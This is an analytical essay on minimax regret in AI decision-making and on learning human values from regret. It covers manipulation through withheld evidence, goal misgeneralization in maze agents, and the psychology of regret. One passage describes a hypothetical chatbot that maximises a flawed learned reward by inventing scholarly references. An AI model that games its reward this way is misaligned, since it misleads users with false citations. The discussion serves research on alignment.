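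An agent that starts out with no idea of what a person wants can still do well, but only if it can undo what it did before it found out. Suppose an AI agent has to accept one of two job offers on a graduate's behalf by midnight and can't reverse its choice. One is a permanent post in a small office. The other is a training scheme that would let her choose between four departments later. Under one reward function in the set, the four departments are equally bad and the small office is better. Under another, the four departments are equally good and the small office is bad. Whichever offer the agent accepts, its proportional regret is 1 under one of these reward functions, and no later correction can reduce it.

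The training scheme looks like the better choice because it leaves more room for a correction, but the worst case is equally bad for both offers, so the rule ranks them equally. If the agent gave equal probability to five reward functions, each favouring a different one of the five jobs, the scheme would be the right choice four times out of five. Turner concludes that protection against every possible reward function is too much to ask here, and abandons worst-case regret. Elsewhere in the thesis, he studies an agent that maximises its average performance over a range of plausible goals while it waits to learn the real one. This approach needs the probabilities that minimax regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

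### An option nobody takes

Minimax regret has another awkward property, which doesn't depend on the size of the set. The agent is about to throw out the papers when it learns that an archivist in town would catalogue them. Cataloguing would leave the papers spread across the house for months, and would be worth 0 points if the woman wants the space and 12 if she cares about the papers.

| Option | If she wants space | If she cares about the papers | Largest regret without archivist | Largest regret with archivist |
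|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away | 12 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Box up | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Catalogue | 0 | 12 | not available | 12 |

The agent now boxes the papers instead of throwing them away because hiring the archivist has become an option, even though it doesn't hire the archivist and the results of boxing and throwing away are exactly the same as before.

An agent with probabilities for the two reward functions would rank throwing the papers away against boxing them in the same way whether or not the archivist existed. One could defend the reversal by arguing that, if the papers matter to the woman, throwing them away loses more once the archivist makes it possible to do something wonderful with them, but boxing them gives up the same opportunity. The reversal also gives other people a way to influence the agent. A storage company that wants the papers boxed only has to make the agent believe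 that there is an archivist, without offering the woman anything.

Proportional regret doesn't solve this, because it depends on the worst option as well as the best. With only the two original options, throwing the papers away and boxing them tie, each with a largest proportional regret of 1. If the agent can also set fire to the attic, worth −95 under both reward functions, the largest proportional regret becomes 5/100, or 0.05, for throwing the papers away and 7/107, or about 0.065, for boxing them. This breaks the tie in favour of throwing them away, even though no sane agent would consider setting the fire.

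The agent could also choose at random. With the archivist available, an even chance of throwing the papers away or cataloguing them is worth 6 points on average under either reward function. Its regret is therefore 6, which is lower than the 7 for boxing them. A regret minimiser that is allowed to choose at random would never box the papers here, though the woman might object to having the decision left to chance.

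### When someone else controls the evidence

The storage company had to invent an archivist, but someone can sometimes steer a worst-case reasoner using only true statements. In *Identification Design*, Rosenthal (2026) considers a policymaker who must choose between medical treatments using data that a researcher releases. Everything in the data is accurate, but the researcher decides what to leave out. The policymaker treats every explanation that fits the released data as possible.

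The main results concern a policymaker who uses maximin. In one example, the full data show that patients do better without a treatment, with an average outcome of 0.25 instead of 0.125. If the researcher leaves out which group each patient belonged to, the policymaker can no longer tell whether doctors gave the treatment mostly to those who would benefit. The worst case is then 0.05 without the treatment and 0.10 with it, so he chooses the treatment.

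In an appendix, Rosenthal asks whether minimising worst-case regret would protect a decision-maker from a researcher who controls what data he sees. It doesn't if he has to pick one treatment outright. For any treatment and any true state of affairs, the researcher can release the data in a way that makes that treatment minimise his worst-case regret. In the proof, she releases nothing useful, so for all he knows, each treatment might be the worst possible while all the others are the best possible. All the treatments then tie for the same largest regret, and the result assumes that ties go her way.

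If the policymaker can instead randomise, giving each of $n$ treatments an equal chance keeps his largest regret to at most $(n-1)/n$ of the range of outcomes. When one treatment is in fact the worst possible and the others are the best possible, the regret from choosing it outright is the whole range. This is more than the regret from randomising, so no release of data can make him choose that treatment outright.

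This protection is weaker than it may sound. With two treatments and no information, a policymaker who minimises worst-case regret tosses a coin and still gives patients the bad treatment half the time. A researcher who wants the bad treatment used more therefore gains by withholding evidence. Rosenthal also notes that real policymakers rarely randomise. An AI agent could do so easily, but whoever controls what it learns about a person's wishes could still move it from a good choice to a coin toss.

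### Training against the worst case

Minimax regret is also used in training, where the uncertainty is about which situations an agent will face. In unsupervised environment design, a program generates practice situations, called levels, and an automated adversary picks those where the agent's regret is largest. This avoids levels that are too easy. It also avoids impossible levels, because regret is zero when even the best policy fails.

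*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tests whether minimising worst-case regret helps against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the test, the agent is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

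Ordinary training maximises the average score, which barely drops if this mistake affects few mazes. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of mazes, and each maze is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce such a mouse. An adversary that looks for regret would show it only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent can see everything relevant about the maze, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however common each maze becomes.

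They then compared the methods in three simple grid worlds. They varied the share of revealing levels, in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random training, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were revealing, or 1% in one of the worlds. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest of them, which could also edit existing levels and had access to the best possible score in each, performed well in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested.

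An agent normally has to estimate the best possible score, and here it used the highest score it had ever achieved on a level. This caused problems in the third world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the revealing levels, so the agent seldom got a high score by luck, and its estimated regret was too low. The adversary then chose the wrong levels, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary random training.

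These results are good evidence that minimax regret can help an agent learn the goal its rewards describe, but not that it helps when the rewards describe the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in the revealing levels, and they acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in exactly such rare cases. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the adversary would have found mazes in which it went for the cheese instead, and training on those mazes would have taught it to go to the corner.

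### When training stalls

The adversary can also get stuck on mazes where the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent scores 1 for reaching it and −1 for going the wrong way. The agent can only guess, so its average score is 0 and its regret is 1, however long it trains. In the ordinary mazes, regret is never more than 0.9. So the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent stops learning to solve the ordinary ones.

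One experiment tested this with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. Pulling it scores 1 and pulling any other scores −1. The adversary can mark the correct lever or hide which one it is, and hiding it multiplies the scores by 10. Guessing randomly when the lever is hidden has an expected regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever when the correct one is marked has a regret of only 2. Minimax regret counts only the larger figure, so an agent that guesses randomly when the lever is hidden is as good as any other by that standard, even if it pulls a wrong lever every time the correct one is marked. The standard method trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levers, and the agent ended up unable to use the markings.

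Beukman and colleagues propose a repair in which the agent first reduces regret as far as it can on the levels where regret is largest. It then keeps its behaviour on those levels fixed, minimises its worst regret on the remaining levels it can tell apart from them, and repeats the process. With this method, the agent picked the marked lever every time and did no worse when the lever was hidden. In a simulated walking task, one robot's average score was 321, compared with −19 under the standard method. The repair requires knowing which observations could have come from the earlier levels, which may be impractical outside simple simulations.

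The researchers designed these tests to bring out the problem, and they say it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that current methods measure regret badly, which keeps the adversary from settling on the hopeless levels. They expect stalling to matter more as measurements improve.

The same thing can happen when the uncertainty is about a person's wishes. For example, an agent might have three possible reward functions, the first two of which conflict so badly that every plan has a regret of at least 10 under one of them. Two plans have a regret of exactly 10 under both. Under the third reward function, one of these plans has a regret of 9 and the other has none. Minimax regret ranks the two plans equally, even though the second is never worse and would be much better if the third reward function is correct. Comparing the plans' next-largest regrets until they differ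 would break the tie. Beukman and colleagues mention a refinement of this kind as future work.

### Small errors and large regret

In practice, developers usually train a single reward function on people's judgements instead of keeping a set. They check that its errors are small, then train an agent to maximise it. The agent can have large regret even if the errors are tiny on average, because the average depends on what is common in the data, while the agent is trained to find whatever scores highest, however rare it is in the data.

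Suppose a chatbot's answers are worth between 0 and 1. Good ordinary answers are worth 0.9, and the learned reward function scores them correctly. One answer in a thousand in the data contains invented references. These answers are worth 0, but the learned function gives them 1 because they look scholarly. The function's average error is only 0.001, but a chatbot trained to maximise the learned score will invent references every time, with a regret of 0.9.

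A short argument shows how small the error would have to be. Let $a^*$ be the answer that is really best and $\hat{a}$ the one the learned function prefers. To prefer $\hat{a}$, the function must overrate it, underrate $a^*$, or both, and these two errors must add up to at least the regret. Each counts towards the average error $\epsilon$ in proportion to how often that answer appears in the data. If the rarer of the two makes up a share $d$ of the data, then

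$$R(a^*) - R(\hat{a}) \le \frac{\epsilon}{d}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $d = 0.001$, the limit on regret is 1, which rules out nothing. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001, or below 0.0000001 if only one answer in a million was an invented reference.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove more general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error there are realistic datasets for which the regret can still be large. They also show that similar problems remain when developers penalise the agent for straying too far from its original behaviour, as is common with chatbots.

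In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw the much stronger conclusion that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that a formal objective never captures exactly what its developers want, that training never produces a system that satisfies the objective exactly, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The references example supports their worry about hidden errors, but it also suggests a less drastic remedy, which is to collect new judgements on the answers the trained chatbot actually gives.

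Minimax regret might also help here. The agent could keep every reward function that fits the data with an average error of at most 0.001, instead of trusting only the learned one. The data contain almost no information about the rare answers, so their reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The largest possible regret is then about 0.9 for inventing references and about 0.1 for an ordinary answer, so the agent gives ordinary answers.

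But this depends on no answer being worth more than 1. Without that assumption, the rare answers could be worth up to 2 points and the average error would still be only 0.001. An ordinary answer would then have a largest regret of about 1.1, compared with about 0.9 for inventing references, so the agent would invent references in case they were very valuable. Maximin would still choose the ordinary answers. Regan and Boutilier's method would first ask a person about the rare answers, which works if the person checks the references.

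## Does regret avoid the problem of specifying values?

Minimax regret needs a set of reward functions that might be right, which someone has to specify. People's regrets are easier to collect, since anyone can say that she wishes she had taken the other job. If an AI system could infer people's values from such regrets, nobody would have to write those values down.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay on AI systems that learn human values from data, uses the term "specification problem" for the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI system, as distinct from computing that behaviour. A definition can solve this problem even if it could never be used in practice. For example, it may assume unlimited computing power, or require putting a person into simulated worlds with false memories of her life to see what she does. Any difficulty that remains under these assumptions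 can't be due to a shortage of data or computing power.

The essay considers having an AI learn a reward function from human behaviour and then maximise it. It calls this ambitious because the AI is supposed to do better for people than they do for themselves, which it couldn't do by copying them. For example, a man who misses his train every Monday probably doesn't want to miss it. To help him, the AI has to know which of his actions are mistakes.

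### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't reveal which actions are mistakes. As before, a person's planner $p$ turns her reward function $R$ into behaviour $\pi$. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner that turns $R$ into $\pi$. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

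Suppose a man works late on 200 evenings in a row when he could have gone home. Here are four explanations, with hypothetical rewards for each evening.

| What he wants | How he plans | Regret over 200 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | Works late whatever he wants | 0 |
| To do whatever he in fact does (worth 1) | Picks the action with the highest reward | 0 |
| Not to do what he in fact does (worth −1) | Picks the action with the lowest reward | 200 |
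| To be at home (worth 0.7, against 0.4 for work) | Overestimates how urgent the work is | 60 |

Most people would find the last explanation the most sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, and anyone can construct similar ones for any behaviour. All four predict the same evenings, but they imply a regret of 0, 60 or 200. The man's behaviour therefore doesn't determine his regret without an assumption about how he plans.

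### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Under the standard way of converting length to probability, each extra bit halves the explanation's probability before any evidence comes in.

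A preference for short explanations favours the strange explanations in the table, though one would expect it to rule them out. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that description, such as "do this regardless of what you want", turns it into a degenerate explanation. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

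Suppose it takes 1,000,000 bits to describe everything the man would ever do. A degenerate explanation might add 100 bits. The sensible explanation must also specify which of his actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, which might add 10,000 bits. A preference for simplicity would then favour the degenerate explanation by a factor of $2^{9{,}900}$.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but can't prove, that sensible explanations need so much extra information. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, which seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of someone's behaviour would have to include the right size of the effect for each product. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures, and sometimes change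 when a person hears an argument.

The conjecture seems plausible, but much of the difficulty remains even if it's false. Once an observer has a sensible pair $(p, R)$, a couple of minus signs are enough to describe the opposite pair, in which the person has the opposite preferences and plans against them. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell the two apart.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations either. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate explanations in the table, but not an explanation that uses one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

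Looking inside the person's head is more promising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If an observer could see that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she would seem to want the money. But the observer would first have to know which process in her brain represents the cards.

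People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since observation can't justify these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong.

### Treating regret as true information about values

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests regret as one such assumption. A person's statements of regret are part of her behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. A sufficiently strange planner can explain why she says "I wish I'd gone home" when she doesn't. Armstrong therefore proposes stipulating that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function. Since no observation could confirm this, he treats it as part of the definition of what she values.

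In the simplest version of his sword example, a man has a 50% chance of receiving a sword and a 50% chance of receiving an iPhone. He then says either that he is happy with the gift or that he is unhappy with it. Four numbers describe what he might care about:

- $\alpha$ is how much more he values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- $\beta$ is how much he likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whichever gift he gets.
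- $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are how much extra he likes saying "happy" after getting the sword and after getting the iPhone.

Suppose he says "happy" when he gets the sword and "unhappy" when he gets the iPhone. If he is perfectly rational, saying "happy" must be worth at least as much as saying "unhappy" after the sword, and at most as much after the iPhone:

$$\beta + \gamma \ge 0, \qquad \beta + \delta \le 0.$$

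If he is perfectly anti-rational, meaning he always does what he wants least, both inequalities reverse. In either case, we can't infer anything about $\alpha$, because he didn't choose the gift. With the assumption about regret, we can also infer that $\alpha \ge 0$, so he wants the sword at least as much as the iPhone.

The man could still be anti-rational. He would want the sword and want to lie about it, but be so bad at getting what he wants that he tells the truth. With $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = -1$, he is honest and rational, and his regret about what he says is 0. With $\gamma = -1$ and $\delta = 1$, he says the same things but loses 1 point whichever gift he gets, so his regret is 1.

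This may not matter to someone choosing his next present, because he wants the sword either way. It would matter more to an agent that had to predict how well he will manage on his own. The assumption also fixes only the sign of $\alpha$, not whether the sword is worth 0.1 points more to him or 100. An agent would need to know that to compare the sword with other things he wants.

Armstrong himself thinks the assumption works only up to a point, because people don't always mean what they say. Someone who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved but formal relative may say he is delighted with it even if he isn't. An accurate version of the assumption would need a complicated list of conditions for when to believe expressions of regret. Simplicity would then be much less useful for ruling out explanations in which a person is rational when he acts and anti-rational when he talks. One option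 is to ask people when their regret is genuine, but the agent would then have to assume that their answers are true.

One reader imagined a disorder that makes a person regret every choice, so that no one could infer her preferences from her regret. Ordinary people can be in this position too. A woman choosing between caring for her mother and accepting a job abroad may regret whatever she does, because both matter to her.

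Armstrong also warns that regret needs to be balanced with other assumptions, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser". If regret alone defines what is bad for people, we have no grounds to object when an agent talks a holidaymaker out of wanting the lake house. To object, we need some other source of information about her values.

### What people actually regret

Psychological research gives several reasons to be careful with felt regret. A developer would often like to ask people in advance how much they would regret something, but their forecasts can be wrong. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) asked students to play a pricing game. *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) describes how each player ranked household products by price in two ways, then bet on one of the rankings. Players expected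 to feel more regret if the ranking they had rejected turned out to be correct than if both were wrong, but those who lost in the first way felt no more regret than those who lost in the second.

Gilbert and colleagues found the same pattern among subway passengers. Passengers expected to feel more regret if they narrowly missed a train, but those who had narrowly missed one didn't feel more regret. According to Innovations Report's *Regrets, we’ve really had a few*, they had expected to blame themselves, but blamed things like badly posted subway maps instead.

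Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected the players in the pricing game felt little regret because the experimenters had offered the losers a consolation prize. They ran a similar game with a 10-dollar prize and nothing for losers, and had participants mark their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. Those who lost narrowly averaged 146 millimetres, while those who only imagined losing narrowly averaged 104, so this time people had underestimated their regret. In a gambling game afterwards, 78% of those who had lost narrowly refused to risk their winnings on one more card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined it.

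This result is weaker than it looks. The analysis left out 12 of the 30 people who were told they had lost narrowly, because they suspected a trick. Those 12 reported an average of only 95 millimetres, and including them would lower the average for real narrow losses to about 125 millimetres. Neither experiment compared losers who got a consolation prize with losers who didn't, so the effect of the prize is also a guess. If the guess is right, an agent could reduce people's regret by giving them a small present whenever it let them down.

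The game also shows that felt regret depends on what people compare their choice with. Seven products can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and every loser would have won 10 dollars with the correct one. But people seem to have compared their choice mainly with the other order they had written down. Those who lost clearly would have lost with that order too, and they reported average regret of only 66 millimetres.

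People can overestimate or underestimate how much regret they will feel. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation after making fairly high offers had overestimated their regret, while students who got better marks than expected had slightly underestimated theirs. A developer therefore can't correct these forecasts by scaling them all down.

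### Action, inaction and the passage of time

Felt regret also depends on how a loss came about. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, describe a question by Kahneman and Tversky about two investors. Mr Paul considered switching to another company's shares but didn't, while Mr George did switch. Each would have been 1,200 dollars better off if he had done the opposite. Their mathematical regret is the same, but 92% of respondents thought Mr George would feel worse. An agent that measured value by the strength of felt regret would conclude that the same 1,200 dollars mattered more to Mr George.

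When Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults and asked about their own lives, however, 75% regretted things they hadn't done more than things they had. This might have been because they had more regrets about inaction, so Gilovich and Medvec asked another 30 people to compare their single greatest regret of each kind, and 70% regretted the inaction more. They also asked 77 students, retired professors, university staff and nursing home residents to describe their biggest regrets. Excluding a few about events beyond anyone's control, 63% of these regrets were about failing to act. Eleven were about not pursuing an interest, and nobody regretted time spent on a hobby.

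Gilovich and Medvec argue that the difference depends on time, because people regret actions more at first but failures to act more in the long run. Suppose a woman sold her flat too early and turned down a place at university, and each decision left her 10 points worse off. After a month, she might rate her regret about the sale at 8 and about the university at 4. After twenty years, she might rate them at 2 and 6. An agent would learn to discourage bold decisions if it consulted her after a month, but to encourage them if it consulted her after twenty years.

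The evidence for this change over time is mixed. Two of the original experiments tested what people believe about the regrets of others, and a third asked participants about their own regrets from two periods. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online collection of replications, reports that Yeung and Feldman repeated the work in 2022. They found weaker effects in the telephone survey and the two experiments on beliefs about others, but no support for the effect in the experiment on people's own regrets. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that a 2023 field study of 2,600 people found the shift over time but did not find that inaction clearly dominated their lifetime regrets.

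Researchers have also disagreed about how painful these long-term regrets are. Gilovich and Medvec thought that regrets about inaction remain painful, while Kahneman thought they are mostly wistful and not very troubling. *Varieties of regret*, a joint paper by the two sides, found considerable common ground. A developer would still have to decide whether wistful regret about never taking dancing lessons counts against a life as much as bitter remorse.

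Gilovich and Medvec also distinguish what people regret from what they might do differently if they could live their lives again, which is what earlier researchers had asked about. Someone might answer that she would have bought shares in Apple in the late 1970s, without feeling any regret that she didn't. The later-self test uses almost the same question, so it would count outcomes that she doesn't regret in the ordinary sense.

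### Assuming that people learn

An agent could instead ignore feelings and make an assumption about mathematical regret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer who watches someone discover what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. The paper assumes that her average regret shrinks towards zero as she learns. This assumption is also normative, because it rules out people who persistently act against their own interests.

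The observer can then give good advice by recommending whatever she did last. If each choice is worth at most 1 point, the total regret from following this advice is at most 1 point more than her own. For example, if her regret stays below 100 points over 10,000 evenings, the regret from following the advice stays below 101.

But no method can reliably recover her whole reward function under this assumption. If a viewer soon gives up comedies for thrillers, her later choices will look the same whether she finds comedies nearly as good or hates them. If her streaming service then loses its thrillers, the observer won't know what to suggest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get better results for someone who keeps choosing at random in a particular way that makes better options more likely. As with the woman who might move to a new town, the observer can then infer how much she cares from the probabilities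 of her choices, provided the observer has assumed the right pattern of mistakes.

### Preferring the behaviour with less regret

Another approach is to show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which they prefer. Developers usually assume that people prefer the one with the greater sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the one with less regret, as Kim and colleagues later did for steps of reasoning. When chance plays no part, the regret of a piece of behaviour $x$ is

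$$\mathrm{Reg}(x) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{rewards during } x + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the most that anyone could still earn from a given situation.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car starts close to crashing but only scrapes the wall. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 100. The first clip has a total reward of 0, because nothing bad has happened yet, and the second has −1, so summed reward favours the first. But the first car started in a position worth 0 and ended in one worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second car did the best it could, so its regret is 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

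When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck from regret. Buying a lottery ticket at a bad price then has positive regret even if the ticket wins. Their model assumes that people's choices vary at random according to the curve $\sigma$, that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes.

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind can identify a reward function well enough to act on. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair of pieces of behaviour of a given length. A piece has zero regret exactly when every action in it is the best available, and people will rank such pieces above all the others. An observer can therefore identify the best actions in every situation, and any reward function that predicts the same preferences must make those actions best too. With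 these comparisons, the proof holds whenever people are more likely to prefer the piece with less regret, even if their preferences don't follow the curve $\sigma$.

Summed reward sometimes lacks this property. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an equal chance of winning $w$ points or losing 10. People who judge by summed reward and never make mistakes will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether $w$ is 11, which makes the gamble worth taking, or 9, which doesn't. People who judge by regret will prefer the gamble if $w$ is 11 and the safe action if $w$ is 9, whatever outcome they see.

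Summed reward also causes a problem when tasks can end at different times. An agent that loses 1 point for every step before it reaches its goal should hurry. Adding 2 points to every step means it gains 1 point per step instead, so it does better by never arriving. But when people compare two segments of behavior of equal length, the change raises both totals by the same amount. Their preferences stay the same, so an observer can't use them to tell which reward function is right.

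The proof doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the proof assumes a particular model of how people turn their values into judgements. A person choosing between an option worth 10 points to her and one worth 4 has regrets of 0 and 6, and she prefers the first. Someone with the opposite values, −10 and −4, who always prefers the option with more regret would make the same choice, because her regrets are 6 and 0. Knox and colleagues' model excludes this second person by assumption.

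### How well the regret model predicts people's choices

To test the model, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a simple delivery game. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small gains and losses along the way. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, such as those who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

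The researchers measured each model's error with a standard score that penalises it for giving a low probability to the choice a person actually made. Guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual choice. The regret model was better, but people's choices remained hard to predict. This may be partly because the researchers made the best route difficult to see from most positions, so that participants would sometimes misjudge it.

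Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward function and trained a van on that function. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced nearly optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually scored a little higher.

This is good evidence that people consider where behaviour is leading as well as the rewards along the way. It is weaker evidence that an agent could discover unknown values through regret, because the researchers had taught the participants what everything was worth. The researchers also had a list of everything that mattered in the game, all of it valued in dollars.

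### Does language-model training already use regret?

*Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023), a short talk, suggests that chatbot developers have been using the regret model without knowing it. When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between responses, they usually interpret the learned score of a response as the reward for that response alone. But a response also affects any later turns in the conversation. Ignoring this is justified only if later rewards are given no weight, an assumption Knox considers arbitrary.

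Suppose one response gives the user a quick answer worth 5 points but ends the conversation, while another asks a useful question worth 1 point now that leads to 9 points later. People who judged only the immediate reward would prefer the quick answer, but people who judge by regret will prefer the question, because its regret is 0 and the quick answer's is 5. The scores learned from regret-based judgments already reflect the later turns, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. Knox argues that the calculations are identical under either interpretation, so the method may work because people judge by regret, even though developers describe it as learning rewards.

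Knox offers this as a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues later improved language models by training them explicitly on regret, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't show that ordinary training succeeds for the reason Knox proposes. The hypothesis also requires people to recognise which response is better in the long run. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study often couldn't, since they gave similar immediate ratings to a helpful chatbot and a misleading one.

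If Knox is right, adopting the regret model for single responses changes only how a developer interprets the scores, and the resulting chatbot has the same failures. The choice of model makes a practical difference when people compare longer stretches of conversation. If later rewards have zero weight, the summed-reward model ignores every response after the first, whereas the regret model counts them all.

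### What regret adds to learning values directly

Any attempt to learn values from people needs a theory of when they are mistaken. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests asking a person how she wants her life to go, then learning her values only from lives that go that way. The essay's author points out that this assumes she could be mistaken in anything she does except say how she wants her life to go. But she could be mistaken about that too. For example, she might ask the AI never to try to change her mind, even though its arguments would have helped her.

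The approaches based on regret also assume that some part of a person's behaviour is free of error. Armstrong trusts her expressions of regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trust her long-run habits, and Knox and colleagues trust her judgements of other behaviour. This is reasonable because people are often better at recognising a mistake than at avoiding one. The man who works late may never change his routine, but he might immediately prefer a video of someone who goes home at six. Regret therefore gives developers useful evidence about values and a sensible way to allow for bad luck, but they still have to decide when to believe people.

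*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises two more basic assumptions, that human behaviour is a rough attempt to maximise a single score and that an AI system should maximise that score too. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. On this view, learning a reward function makes sense mainly for narrow tasks where people are willing to put everything on one scale, such as Knox and colleagues' delivery game.

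Suppose that, for the woman with a sick mother and a job offer abroad, going is worth 8 points for her career and 2 for her family, while staying is worth 3 and 7. Going leaves her 5 points short on family, and staying leaves her 5 short on career. An agent can't combine these shortfalls into a single measure of regret without deciding how much career is worth how much family, and she may not have decided that herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such values with several numbers or with ranges. Regret could take the same form, but an agent would then often find that neither option has less regret than the other.

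"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to each AI system's role, which the people affected by the system should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant, not to satisfy every preference its user has. Regret could still be measured by comparing the assistant with a good one. If a man asks for help hiding his income from the tax office, an assistant that refuses might have no regret by this standard, even though he would have preferred its help. But someone would have to define what a good assistant does in such cases before calculating the regret.
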